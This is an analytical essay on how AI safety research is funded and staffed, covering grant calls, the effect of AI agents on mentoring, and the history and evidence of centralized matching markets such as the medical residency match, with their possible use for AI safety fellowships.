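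Recent calls for proposals partly test whether there is more research to fund. The largest with published figures is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. According to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the recipients are in only eight countries.

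The 41 shortlisted projects that got nothing had passed an assessment of relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team, and AISI had helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. AISI has described the fund's £27 million both as the total available and as the amount it awarded in the first round. If it awarded the full £27 million in that round, the average grant was about £450,000, and funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, a small sum compared with what philanthropists expect to give this year. But AISI hasn't said whether it ran out of money or thought the 41 weren't good enough. It said only that the number and range of applications made it optimistic.

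The winners include well-known people from other fields, as we would expect from Myers's results. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, will test whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop makes models more predictable. Both pairs are applying tools they already have to a new problem, which probably takes much less effort than starting again. The risk is that applicants mainly describe their existing work in the funder's terms, and that the funder pays for research that would have happened anyway.

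Another AISI programme had a similar success rate. It received over 300 applications for research on how society can withstand risks from AI, and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

Coefficient Giving's call for technical research was larger, but Coefficient hasn't published the number of applications. It announced the call in 2025 under its old name, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough (Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*). It also invited people who had barely thought about the topics. Partly because of the call, Coefficient made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. It explained that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research, and that funding and talent had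 become the main limits.

Coefficient had said that the amount would depend on quality, so the jump in spending suggests that it found more good proposals than it expected. This is probably the best evidence that a lack of money had been limiting research. It isn't conclusive, because Coefficient also sped up approvals for the call, and the $157 million in grants doesn't show how much new research resulted. Some of the money will have gone to higher salaries, or to people who would have found another funder.

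In September 2026, Coefficient expected to keep rejecting "many proposals, even good ones", so it could concentrate on its most important bets. At least some of the people it rejects could therefore do useful work if another donor paid. But its staff had said in May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps they most wanted to fill. A call for proposals mostly attracts work researchers already want to do, which helps explain why Coefficient closed its governance call in January 2026 (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*).

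Spending much more through open calls may reward people for pleasing funders. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?* argued that this is especially dangerous when researchers don't yet understand the field's central problem, because nobody can reliably tell good work from work that looks good. The commenter thought funders could safely pay for many small, varied projects, but that this approach would stop working with very large sums. Another commenter replied that scarce funding does more harm, because each rejection teaches people to guess what funders want. Both effects seem real. Rejections do less harm as funders approve more applications, but the reward for pleasing funders grows with the money available, so the best amount to spend through open calls probably depends on how well funders can check results afterwards.

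### What AI agents change

AI systems can now do much of the work that junior researchers used to do, which may change how much supervision and research money can buy. In interviews MATS conducted in late 2025, some teams at AI companies said the way they work had completely changed in three years. They were starting to use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to build whole features. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. AI has improved a lot since then, so this may happen sooner.

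The interviewees also said that senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells the agent what to fix. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. If that is still true, AI makes senior engineers, who are already scarce, even more valuable.

A version of the earlier model of a mentor's time shows how both can happen together. As before, the mentor has 16 hours a week and spends an hour on each problem that a junior can't solve. Suppose that agents let each junior run three times as many experiments, and also help them solve more of their problems alone:

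| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Problems each junior meets in a week | 10 | 30 |
| Share the junior solves alone | 60% | 80% |
| Mentor's hours per junior | 4 | 6 |
| Juniors per mentor | 4 | 2.7 |
| Experiments per mentor (one junior without agents = 1) | 4 | 8 |

The mentor's team does twice as much research with a third fewer juniors, so the field would get more done, but newcomers would find it harder to get in. This result depends on the numbers assumed. If juniors with agents could solve 90% of their problems alone, each would need only three hours of the mentor's time, and the mentor could supervise five.

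Agents could also replace the juniors entirely, leaving a senior researcher to direct a group of agents. Money would then be far more useful than it is today, because a funder can buy computing power in a day but can't hire an experienced researcher if none is looking for a job. MATS's computing budgets have already grown much faster than its stipends.

The cost of producing a result worth checking would determine whether computing or judgement is the limit. Suppose a senior researcher can check 16 results a week, or about 69 a month. If each result costs $500 in computing, keeping the researcher busy costs about $35,000 a month. That is more than twice the most that MATS gives a technical fellow, so computing would be the limit. If each result costs $100, about $7,000 a month is enough, and a larger budget would only produce results that nobody has time to check. Falling computing prices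 would therefore make senior researchers' time the limit again, unless AI systems also become good enough to do the checking. Relying on AI systems for this is unusually risky in safety research, because the aim is often to find out whether the AI system can be trusted.

If organisations stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer seniors later, because people learn to judge research by doing it. How much this matters depends on how soon AI can match senior researchers. A funder who expects that within two or three years has little reason to pay for training that takes four, and would do better to spend the money on computing and experienced researchers' time. If the funder expects it to take 15 years, it would do better to keep paying for juniors, even if an agent could do their first year's work more cheaply. In January 2026, Kidd still expected most of the field's hires to be people who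 run experiments, though he thought they would increasingly direct teams of AI assistants. A fellowship could prepare people for that by having them practise choosing and checking experiments, rather than mainly running them.

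## What centralized matching has done in other professions

Most AI safety employers hire independently, each on its own timetable. American hospitals used to hire new doctors the same way, but since 1952 they have used a central match, or clearinghouse, in which hospitals and doctors submit ranked lists and one procedure assigns everyone at once. Other professions have copied it, and a few have given it up, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what a match changes.

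### How the market for new doctors broke down

American doctors start their careers in a hospital training post, formerly called an internship and now a residency. In the early 1900s, hospitals began competing for the best students by hiring them slightly earlier than their rivals did. The economist Alvin Roth describes what followed in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match*. He later redesigned the match's algorithm and has been its paid consultant, so he is not a neutral historian. In the 1920s, a dean at Columbia announced that one New York hospital would wait until April of students' final year, and hoped that others would do the same, but they didn't. By 1945 hospitals were choosing students at the start of their third year, almost two years before the job began.

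Economists call this drift towards ever earlier offers unravelling. Once every hospital was making early offers, none had much of an advantage, and all of them knew less about the students they were choosing. But a hospital that waited alone would have found the best students gone. A student whose third-choice hospital made the first offer and wanted an immediate answer had to accept it or risk never getting a better one.

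In 1945 the medical schools agreed not to release information about students before a set date. This stopped the unravelling, but it created congestion, because hospitals had to make all their offers at about the same time. If a student took several days to turn down a hospital, the hospital's next choice had often accepted another post by then. Hospitals therefore gave students less time to decide. Offers stayed open for 10 days in 1945, and by 1949 the hospitals considered even 12 hours too long. Many sent an offer by telegram and then telephoned to demand an answer. Economists call an offer that expires almost at once an exploding offer.

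American clinical psychologists later tried to avoid this problem with strict rules for a single day of telephone calls. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) explains that employers started calling at 9 a.m., and candidates could hold only one offer at a time and had to reject any others immediately. The market closed at 4 p.m., whether or not employers had finished. If each call and decision took ten minutes, a chain of rejections could have only 42 steps in those seven hours. Employers and candidates learned to act strategically to avoid being left without a match when the market closed. In 1999 the psychologists switched to a clearinghouse, which can work through all the steps on a computer.

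### Deferred acceptance step by step

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the standard matching procedure, deferred acceptance, in 1962. The doctors' match had already used an equivalent procedure for ten years, though nobody showed the two were equivalent until 1984.

Suppose three applicants and three mentors with one place each submit these lists:

| Applicant | Ranking | Mentor | Ranking |
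|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z | X | C, B, A |
| B | X, Z, Y | Y | A, C, B |
| C | Y, X, Z | Z | A, B, C |

The computer works through the lists as if the applicants were applying in rounds:

1. A and B apply to X, and C applies to Y. X prefers B, so X holds B's application and rejects A. Y holds C's.
2. A applies to Y. Y prefers A to C, so Y holds A and rejects C.
3. C applies to X. X prefers C to B, so X holds C and rejects B.
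4. B applies to Z, who has no other application and holds B.

Nobody has any more applications to make, so the held applications become final, matching A with Y, B with Z, and C with X. Mentors accept nobody until the end, so Y could first hold C and then take A without breaking a promise.

This match is stable, meaning no applicant and mentor would both rather have each other than what they got. For example, A would prefer X, but X prefers C. It is also the only stable match in this example, and the procedure gives the same result if the mentors apply to the applicants.

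Now suppose there is no clearinghouse, and Z makes A an early offer that expires that evening. A ranks Z last but accepts for fear of ending up with nothing. Of the four people left, B wants X and C wants Y, and both pairs match.

| | Deferred acceptance | After Z's early offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Y (second choice) | Z (third choice) |
| B | Z (second choice) | X (first choice) |
| C | X (second choice) | Y (first choice) |
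| Applicants' average rank | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Mentors' average rank | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Z is better off, getting A instead of B. A and Y would both like to undo the result, since A prefers Y to Z and Y prefers A to C. But the applicants' average rank is better than in the stable match, because two of them now have their first choice. Over all six people, the average rank is the same in both matches.

A stable match may not be the best one overall. Suppose X prefers C only because C needs less help, and that B's research with X would be worth 10 units to the world, while every other pair's would be worth 5. The match that followed the exploding offer would be worth 20 units in total, and the stable match 15. Deferred acceptance uses only the participants' rankings, so it can't account for benefits that the rankings leave out.

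### What the theorems guarantee

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable match always exists in a two-sided market like this one, whatever the participants' preferences. They also proved that if applicants propose, each gets the best mentor they could have in any stable match. Later theorists showed that applicants who propose can never gain by ranking mentors dishonestly. Applicant A loses nothing by listing mentor X first, because if X rejects A, A has the same chance with mentor Y as if A had listed Y first.

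No stable matching procedure can guarantee that applicants and mentors will all do best by ranking each other honestly. Suppose applicant D prefers mentor V to W, and applicant E prefers W to V, while V prefers E and W prefers D. If everyone is honest and the applicants propose, D goes to V and E to W. But if V lists only E, D has to apply to W, who then drops E. E applies to V, so V gets the preferred applicant by leaving D off the list. Opportunities to gain this way seem to be rare in large markets. When Roth and Elliott Peranson compared the applicant-proposing and hospital-proposing versions on past data from the doctors' match, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different result. The match has used the applicant-proposing version since 1998.

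Other guarantees fail in more complicated markets. An employer with several places can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences or concealing a place, whichever side proposes. If couples want jobs in the same city, there may be no stable match, although the doctors' match has worked well with couples in practice.

Stability can also prevent changes that would help some applicants and hurt none. In Roth's example, two of three applicants could swap places and each get their first choice, while the third kept the same place. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because the third applicant and one of the employers would then prefer each other to their own matches.

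A clearinghouse also doesn't create new places. In the basic model, the same people are unmatched in every stable match, so switching to a different stable procedure can't get them a place.

### Why unstable matches tend to fail

The doctors' match nearly started with a different algorithm. It would have paired students and hospitals that ranked each other first, then those where the student ranked the hospital first and the hospital ranked the student second, then those with the reverse rankings, and so on.

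With the lists above, this algorithm finds no pair who rank each other first. In the second step, it gives B to X and C to Y. Y ranked A first, but A listed X first, so A loses Y and ends up with Z. This is the same unstable result that Z's exploding offer produced. If A had lied and listed Y first, A would have got Y. Medical students noticed the flaw before the first match. A Harvard student, W. Hardy Hendren, organised a national committee that proposed a procedure already in use in Boston, and the match adopted it in time for 1952.

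Britain later tried both stable and unstable algorithms. In the 1960s, British hospitals were also hiring earlier and earlier, and regions of the National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses. Roth compared eight of them in 1991. Cardiff used a stable procedure and kept it. Edinburgh's first procedure was unstable and failed, but the stable one that replaced it lasted. Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield gave up unstable procedures after students and hospitals learned to arrange jobs beforehand.

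The Cambridge and London Hospital schemes survived although they were unstable. Both were small markets in which the participants knew each other, so people who arranged jobs outside the match may have faced more disapproval. Eight schemes are also too few to show that stability determined which ones survived, because the regions differed in other ways. John Kagel and Roth later tested the two kinds of procedure on paid volunteers in a laboratory. Deferred acceptance reduced early hiring much more than Newcastle's algorithm did, which makes it more likely that stability mattered in Britain too.

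### Setting a date without a match

US federal judges hire recent law graduates as clerks, usually for a year or two, and the best clerkships are valuable for a legal career. From 1983 onwards, the judges tried to stop unravelling without a clearinghouse by agreeing on a series of dates before which nobody was supposed to hire, but none of the dates lasted. *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market* (Niederle and Roth, 2003) reports that around 2001, some offers came almost two years before the job began.

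In 2003 the judges agreed to wait until September of students' third and final year. Surveys by Christopher Avery, Christine Jolls, Richard Posner and Roth found that many judges interviewed or made offers early anyway, and that students still felt pressure to accept their first offer. By 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington had stopped following the agreement, and the plan collapsed. The judges started another voluntary plan in 2018.

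Nobody could punish a judge who hired early, and few students would turn down a judge's offer because it came before the agreed date. The medical schools had more power over hospitals because they controlled students' records, but they could use it only to set the date. Even if every judge had complied with a date, they would have faced the same congestion that the hospitals had in the late 1940s.

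### How gastroenterologists lost their match

Doctors who want to specialise in gastroenterology, the treatment of digestive diseases, take a hospital fellowship after three years of residency. A centralized match assigned doctors to these fellowships from 1986, but it was gone by 2000. Niederle and Roth report that this was one of only three failures in about a hundred markets with stable clearinghouses.

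The trouble started when a study recommended training fewer gastroenterologists, and the profession's leaders endorsed a cut of 25–50% over five years. They also made the training a year longer. The number of applicants then fell even faster than the number of places:

| Year | Places in the match | Applicants | Share of advertised places withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 377 | 658 | Not recorded |
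| 1995 | 337 | 433 | 4% |
| 1996 | 298 | 277 | 5% |
| 1997 | 213 | 240 | 16% |
| 1998 | 99 | 148 | 44% |
| 1999 | 14 | Not recorded | 60% |

In 1996, for the first time, there were fewer applicants than places. Programmes that feared being left with nobody began hiring before the match. Each programme that did left fewer applicants for the others, which gave them more reason to hire early too.

The collapse let Niederle and Roth compare the same profession before, during and after a match, using data on 9,180 fellows who finished after 1977. The share who moved to a different hospital for their fellowship was about 8 percentage points higher in the match years than before. After the collapse, it was nearly 10 points lower than in the match's later years. To check whether the match had simply attracted more mobile people, they looked at the same doctors' earlier moves from medical school to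 residency, which showed no similar rise and fall.

Without a match, hospitals hired more of their own residents. Employers who have to decide early and quickly naturally prefer candidates they know, much as AI safety employers trust a colleague's recommendation when they have little time to assess a stranger. But greater mobility under a match doesn't prove that it produces better pairings. Hospitals know a great deal about their own residents, and Niederle and Roth had no data on how well the fellows learned or how their patients did. Their figures after the collapse also cover only three years.

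Gastroenterologists restarted their match in 2006. To make exploding offers pointless, their professional organisations let applicants give up early offers they had already accepted and enter the match. This seems to have worked. In 2026, programmes filled 755 of 759 places (Becker's ASC, *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match*).

### The US Army's experiment

The best test of deferred acceptance comes from the US Army, which moves more than 14,000 officers to new jobs each year. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023, revised August 2025) describes a trial covering 9,577 officers in 115 markets, each containing officers of one rank and occupation, such as infantry captains. The Army randomly chose which markets would use deferred acceptance. Most other evidence on matches comes from studying a single market that switched.

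Officers and units submitted rankings in every market between October and December 2019. In the control markets, a career manager used the rankings to assign officers by hand. Managers usually started with officers who had special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army. They then matched officers and units that had ranked each other first, and placed everyone else as they thought best. In the other markets, managers also handled special cases first, then ran deferred acceptance with the officers proposing. They reviewed the result and changed the assignments of roughly 5–10% of officers, for example when someone wasn't qualified for a job.

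Managers in about 14% of the control markets used deferred acceptance despite their instructions, and some who were told to use it didn't. The estimates below compare the markets as the Army originally assigned them, so they probably understate what full use of the algorithm would do.

| Outcome | Control markets | Difference with deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Changes managers made to assignments, per officer | 1.38 | 0.49 fewer |
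| Time to finalise assignments | About 26 days | 3.4 days less |
| Officers who could form a pair that both sides preferred | 9.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Officers who left the Army by the end of the first year | 6.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Officers with the top performance rating in the first year | 48.3% | 0.6 points lower, consistent with no effect |

The saving in managers' work is the clearest benefit. The fall in first-year departures, about one extra officer kept for every 90, is also worth having, but after two years the difference was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Promotions didn't change on average, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 1 percentage point in the share of officers with the top rating in the first year.

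Deferred acceptance helped more where the manager was new. Just over half of the managers had never run one of these markets. In their markets, it raised first-year retention by 1.9 points and promotions by 2.9 points, and managers finished 6.5 days sooner. Experienced managers finished no faster with it, and their officers showed no clear benefit. This difference is plausible, since an algorithm can add more when the person it replaces is still learning. But the Army didn't assign managers' experience at random, and Davis and colleagues compared several kinds of subgroup, so this result is less certain than the average effects.

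### Private deals before the ranking

One reason for the small average effects is that many officers and units had already agreed to match with each other. About 45% of officers in both kinds of market got a job where officer and unit had ranked each other first. Some of these pairs must have simply preferred each other, so Davis and colleagues tested for prior agreement by looking at units with several identical jobs. A unit had to submit a separate ranking for each job, but an officer had no reason to prefer one identical listing to another. In just over 90% of cases, officers who wanted such a unit put first the listing that had ranked them first, more than twice the rate expected by chance. Somebody had probably told them which listing to choose.

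Such a deal can undermine deferred acceptance. In the earlier example, Z could tell A, "I'll rank you first if you rank me first." If A agrees and ranks Z first, the algorithm matches A with Z, B with X and C with Y in the first round. Z gets the same result as with an exploding offer, but through the clearinghouse. The theorem about honest ranking doesn't protect A from this pressure, because it assumes that mentors' rankings don't depend on what applicants promise them.

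After the trial, the Army adopted deferred acceptance in all its markets. It also made officers and units accept rules against asking about each other's rankings. Private deals still seem to have become more common. In the trial's deferred acceptance markets, 30% of officers who answered a survey afterwards said their first-ranked job wasn't their true first choice. In comparable markets, the figure was 46% one year later and 38% two years later. Davis and colleagues expect similar deals wherever the two sides meet repeatedly, and think they may be even more common in smaller organisations.

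The trial doesn't show what would happen if a market with no central body adopted a match. Even the control markets had a common deadline, rankings from both sides, and an official who assigned everyone. Officers there faced no exploding offers, so the trial couldn't test whether the algorithm prevents them.

### New teachers and Navy doctors

Teach For America, a nonprofit that places recent graduates in schools with many poor pupils, gives a better idea of what can happen when deferred acceptance replaces exploding offers. Under its old system in Chicago, teachers interviewed with schools in rounds, and a teacher who received an offer had to accept it or leave the programme. Schools therefore had a reason to make a good teacher an offer in an early round, before meeting the other teachers.

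Jonathan Davis, who later worked on the Army trial, persuaded Teach For America to try deferred acceptance for its 2014 high-school teachers. Elementary teachers stayed on the old system, so he could compare the two groups. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Matching Teach For America Teachers to Schools, by Jonathan Davis* (Roth, 2021), about half of the teachers preferred their new match to the one they would probably have got under the old system, and very few were worse off. The share who completed their two-year commitment rose by 6–12%. In an earlier analysis, *Deferred Acceptance Mechanisms Can Improve Match Quality* (Davis, 2016), the share of teachers who left by the end of the first school year fell by 5 percentage points.

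These effects are much larger than the Army's, probably because the old system was much worse than having a manager read everybody's rankings. But the evidence is weaker, because it comes from one programme in one city, and anything else that changed for high-school teachers but not elementary teachers could have affected the result.

The US Navy's experience is evidence on whether people will accept a match. Assignment officers normally place the Navy's doctors. *Detailing Marketplace* (Childers, Beasley and Schofer, 2017) describes the start of a pilot that used market design to fill that year's posts in emergency medicine. *A position assignment experiment among active duty United States Navy physicians* (Childers, Mingo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot came to cover 231 assignments, involving 174 doctors and 23 commands. Beforehand, only 38% of the doctors surveyed said they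 would prefer deferred acceptance. Afterwards, 79% of the doctors who had taken part and 88% of the commands wanted to keep it.

The two surveys used different questions, and the first wasn't limited to participants, which may explain part of the increase. But doctors who had been through the process liked it more than the first survey suggested they would. Opposition to a match beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel after using one.

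### Whether a match holds down pay

In 2002 a group of doctors led by Paul Jung brought an antitrust suit against the operator of the match, many hospitals and several medical organisations, including the Association of American Medical Colleges. The doctors argued that the match kept residents' pay low. Each applicant gets a single binding assignment on terms the hospital has already set, so applicants can't use one offer to bargain for a better one. In 2004 Congress passed a law protecting the match from such claims, and the court dismissed the case. No court decided whether the match had lowered pay.

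Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin showed in 2006 how a centralized match could hold down pay. In their model, each hospital sets one salary for a post before it knows who will fill it. Suppose two hospitals are hiring two doctors who care only about pay, and one doctor is better than the other. The better doctor is worth an extra $40,000 to the first hospital and an extra $20,000 to the second. If the hospitals could bid for a particular doctor, the second would offer the better one up to $20,000 above the basic salary. The first would have to match this, so the better doctor would earn a bonus of at least $20,000 and the other might earn none.

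With salaries fixed in advance, a hospital has to pay its bonus even if it gets the weaker doctor, so it bids more cautiously. Neither hospital can offer a predictable bonus, because the other would either beat it by a dollar or not bother to compete. In the model's equilibrium, both choose their bonuses at random, and the two bonuses total $15,000 on average instead of $20,000. The better doctor gets about $11,700 and the other about $3,300, so the gap between them also narrows. Real hospitals don't set salaries at random, but they do advertise one salary for everyone who takes a given post.

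In 2015, Nikhil Agarwal used data on family medicine to test whether the match lowers residents' pay. New doctors will accept lower pay at a hospital that trains them well, and good hospitals have few places. He estimated that even with competitive salaries and no match, residents would earn on average at least $23,000 a year less than the value of their work, in effect paying tuition. He concluded that the limited number of places, rather than the design of the match, probably caused the low pay.

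Comparing fields with and without a match also gives evidence against a large effect on pay. Niederle and Roth found that after the gastroenterology match collapsed, pay in that field was no different from pay in similar fields that still had a match. This evidence is not decisive, because hospitals often pay all trainees in the same year of training the same amount. If the main residency match lowered pay generally, it could have lowered pay in fellowships without a match too.

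The match probably isn't the main reason residents earn little, though it could still reduce pay somewhat. Deferred acceptance also doesn't require fixed salaries. In 1982, Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford described a version in which firms raise their wage offers as the procedure runs. Crawford later proposed letting hospitals list several possible salaries for a post, so doctors could rank each combination of hospital and salary.

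The dispute returned to Congress in March 2025, when a House subcommittee wrote to hospitals and medical organisations about the match. In May, the subcommittee held a hearing on the exemption. According to the AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, critics there said that the match restricted residents' pay and mobility, while other witnesses warned that abolishing it could make placement disorderly and unfair. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, didn't testify. In December, the NRMP (2025) replied that the inquiry rested on significant misunderstandings and argued that repealing the exemption wouldn't fix the problems that worried Congress.

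The House Judiciary Committee's staff were not persuaded, and in March they published *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), which calls the match a hiring monopoly that harms doctors and patients. The committee asked Congress to repeal the antitrust exemption, according to MLex's *Medical residency program burdens market, US House committee report says* (2026). Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill to do so in April, according to Perlman's *Bill Floated To Nix Medical Residency Antitrust Exemption* (2026).

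New lawsuits concern the stage before the match, when doctors apply to hospitals. In one, a doctor accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) of monopolising the main application system and overcharging for it. Roth (2026) describes the complaint in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*. It alleges that about 64,000 applicants pay an average of $1,800 each. The doctor sent 81 applications. Electronic forms made it easy to apply to dozens of hospitals, and Roth argues that the match removed congestion from job offers but that it has reappeared in applications and interviews. Hospitals have to assess applicants before they can rank them for the match, so the match can't reduce that work.

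## Would a central match improve the allocation of safety researchers?

The matches for doctors, teachers and Army officers give a fair idea of when a clearinghouse helps. Many people and posts have to come onto the market at about the same time. The posts have to be similar enough for one person to rank several of them, and employers have to set their terms beforehand. There also has to be something for the match to fix, such as offers that come too early or expire too quickly, or applicants who hold several offers while others wait. Fellowships meet some of these conditions, and jobs meet almost none:

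| Condition | Fellowships | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Many people and places at once | Yes at MATS; other programmes are smaller | No, employers hire when they need someone |
| Similar posts | Partly, since one person may suit several streams | Rarely |
| Terms fixed beforehand | Yes, programmes publish their stipends | Often negotiable for senior people |
| Early or exploding offers | Some short deadlines, little sign of earlier offers | Little evidence |
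| Applicants with several offers | Some, but nobody has counted them | Probably some experienced people |

An annual match for jobs would leave the average new vacancy empty for six months. The jobs also have little in common. The 69 vacancies open at eight organisations on one day in June included chiefs of staff as well as researchers, and few people could sensibly rank both. The case for a match therefore rests on fellowships.

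### When fellowships make their offers

Most of the dates below come from the programmes themselves. The exceptions are the dates for MATS's autumn offers, from a fellowship listing by preetharaj (2026), and for Anthropic's July cohort, from the listings site Opportunity Desk (2026). MATS's summer deadline comes from *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a notice on the EA Forum.

| Programme | Applications closed | Offers | Start |
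|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (Constellation) | 26 September 2025 | 6 November | 5 January 2026 |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 2 October 2025 | Around mid-November | 5 January 2026 |
| Anthropic | 12 January 2026 | – | May and July 2026 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 18 January 2026 | Before 10 May | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, later round | 26 April 2026 | Rolling | 20 July 2026 |
| Astra (Constellation) | 3 May 2026 | – | September 2026 |
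| OpenAI | 3 May 2026 | By 25 July | 14 September 2026 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | Late July or early August | 28 September 2026 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | Early to mid-November | 19 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 18 October 2026 | Rolling | January 2027 |

Astra and MATS both started on 5 January 2026, and Astra, OpenAI and MATS all started in September. Nobody could sensibly do two of these at once, so anyone with several offers had to turn down all but one.

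Suppose our physics graduate applied to Astra and MATS in the autumn of 2025. Astra offers her a place on 6 November and wants an answer within a few days, but MATS won't reply until the middle of the month. If she prefers MATS, she has to guess her chances there before she answers Astra. If a central match covered both programs, she could rank MATS first and Astra second without risking her place at Astra.

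There is little evidence that short deadlines push fellows into places they like less. One fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort reports in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that MATS wanted an answer within a few days. The fellow accepted, then had to give up a master's place at Carnegie Mellon and cancel some housing in a hurry. But Astra and OpenAI had already rejected the fellow, so there was no other fellowship to wait for. yeedrag had offers from Astra and ERA, and dropped out of the final round at LASR, a London programme, after accepting Astra's. Neither describes having to take a less preferred place. A few days is also much longer than the hours that hospitals gave medical students to answer in the late 1940s.

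There is little sign of unravelling either. MATS planned to close applications 95 days before its winter 2026 programme began, and closed them 135 days before the winter 2027 one. It added central evaluations in between, which may explain the extra 40 days. Offers still arrive about two months before the winter programme begins, compared with nearly two years at the worst point in the market for new doctors.

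Applicants complain more about deadlines that fall together. A MATS fellow who had applied to seven programmes writes in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* that a week is enough for one programme's second round but not for several. The fellow expects the best candidates to skip the less prestigious programme when two deadlines coincide. Astra, OpenAI and Pivotal all closed applications on 3 May 2026, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. A match wouldn't help with this, because programmes would still have to assess applicants before ranking them.

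### What MATS has already centralized

In summer 2026, MATS screened all its applicants centrally for the first time, but mentors still reviewed those who passed and drew up their own lists. Central screening determines which applicants mentors see, while a central match would assign applicants to mentors based on both sides' preferences. Even with perfect screening, a fellow could end up with her fourth-choice mentor while her first-choice mentor accepted an applicant that mentor liked less than her.

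MATS has since adopted a central match within its own programme. Its *Frequently asked questions* describes a "final matching process" for winter 2027 that uses both sides' rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer, but does not specify the algorithm. The main open question is whether a match should cover several programmes.

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows how the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026 had ranked the streams they joined:

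| Fellow's ranking of the stream | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on the fellow's list | 18 | 17% |

So 61% went to one of their top three choices. Many of the 18 in the last row had submitted no list. Excluding all 18, 44% went to their first choice and 73% to one of their top three.

These figures cover only people who accepted their offers. MATS made 126 offers, and 18 people had not accepted theirs. The share of all offers that came from the applicant's first choice was therefore between 32%, if none of those 18 did, and 46%, if all of them did, which seems unlikely.

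The figures also don't show how many fellows were placed in the wrong stream. A fellow in her fourth-choice stream may have lost out to people whom her first three choices preferred. A better procedure could help her only if one of those three had ranked her above someone it took. MATS has both the fellows' and the streams' rankings and could count such cases, but it published only the fellows' side.

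MATS planned for about 120 fellows and had a waiting list of 63, so the 18 unused offers don't mean 18 empty places. MATS hasn't published where those 18 people went. If most of them chose Astra or Anthropic, a match across programmes would have kept MATS from making offers that people didn't want. If they took jobs or stayed in their PhDs, a match would have changed very little.

MATS had tried partial centralization in the previous cohort, adding some central review to the streams' own. It concluded that this produced no visible jump in mentors' ratings. The share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 did rise, from 25% to 40%. A rise that large would happen by chance only about one time in 40, but different mentors rated each cohort.

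Even a clear rise in the ratings would have been evidence about screening rather than matching, because the ratings can't show whether a fellow would have done better with another mentor. When MATS published the analysis in May, it had no ratings for the summer 2026 cohort, the first with full central screening.

Screening still matters to a match, because a match takes everyone's rankings as given. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares two ways of scoring applicants in earlier cohorts of 86 and 59 fellows. Central review scores accounted for 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A stripped-down version of the language-model grading that MATS adopted in summer 2026 accounted for 5% and 6%, about what random numbers would give. MATS says the comparison is unfair to the new system, since the full version uses much more information. If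 the new grading is worse, though, no matching algorithm could correct for it.

### The ELLIS doctoral match

The closest precedent is the PhD programme of ELLIS, a European initiative that connects students with leading AI researchers. Each student has an adviser and a co-adviser in different countries. Mordig, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Sided Matching Markets in the ELLIS 2020 PhD Program*, describe a round with about 500 students and 100 evaluators, which ran from December 2020 to March 2021. It had four main steps:

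1. Students named up to five research fields and could rank up to ten professors. An algorithm then gave each application to three evaluators, such as postdocs working for the professors. Each evaluator had about 15 applications to score.
2. Professors scored the students who were left and stated how many they could interview. The algorithm assigned each student up to three interviews. Even the most popular students got no more than three this way, which left room for less visible candidates.
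3. After the interviews, both sides revised their rankings, and the algorithm assigned each student to at most one adviser.
4. Advisers sent acceptance letters and found the co-advisers themselves, without an algorithm.

The algorithm, PolyGS, is deferred acceptance for markets where both sides can have several partners, with students proposing. When PolyGS assigned interviews, each student applied to her three favourite professors at once, and a professor with room for ten held the ten best applications.

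Professors often gave several students the same score. ELLIS ran the final assignment ten times, breaking the remaining ties at random, and kept the version with the most matches. This produced one or two more matches.

Every student who reached the final assignment got an adviser, and most got their first choice. Every participating adviser got at least one student. These results are less impressive because ELLIS had already removed weak applicants and some students for whom it couldn't find enough interviews. Mordig and colleagues think people's preferences had settled during the earlier steps and that the algorithm mainly helped place those who remained. They had no comparison group and didn't follow the students afterwards, so nobody can tell from these results whether the match improved the students' research.

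The earlier steps of ELLIS's process are more relevant to AI safety than the final one. ELLIS used its algorithm to divide the work of reading applications and interviewing people, which takes up much of the time in fellowship admissions. ELLIS also let students rank advisers again after meeting them. In MATS's winter 2027 process, applicants rank streams when they apply, before mentors have interviewed anyone.

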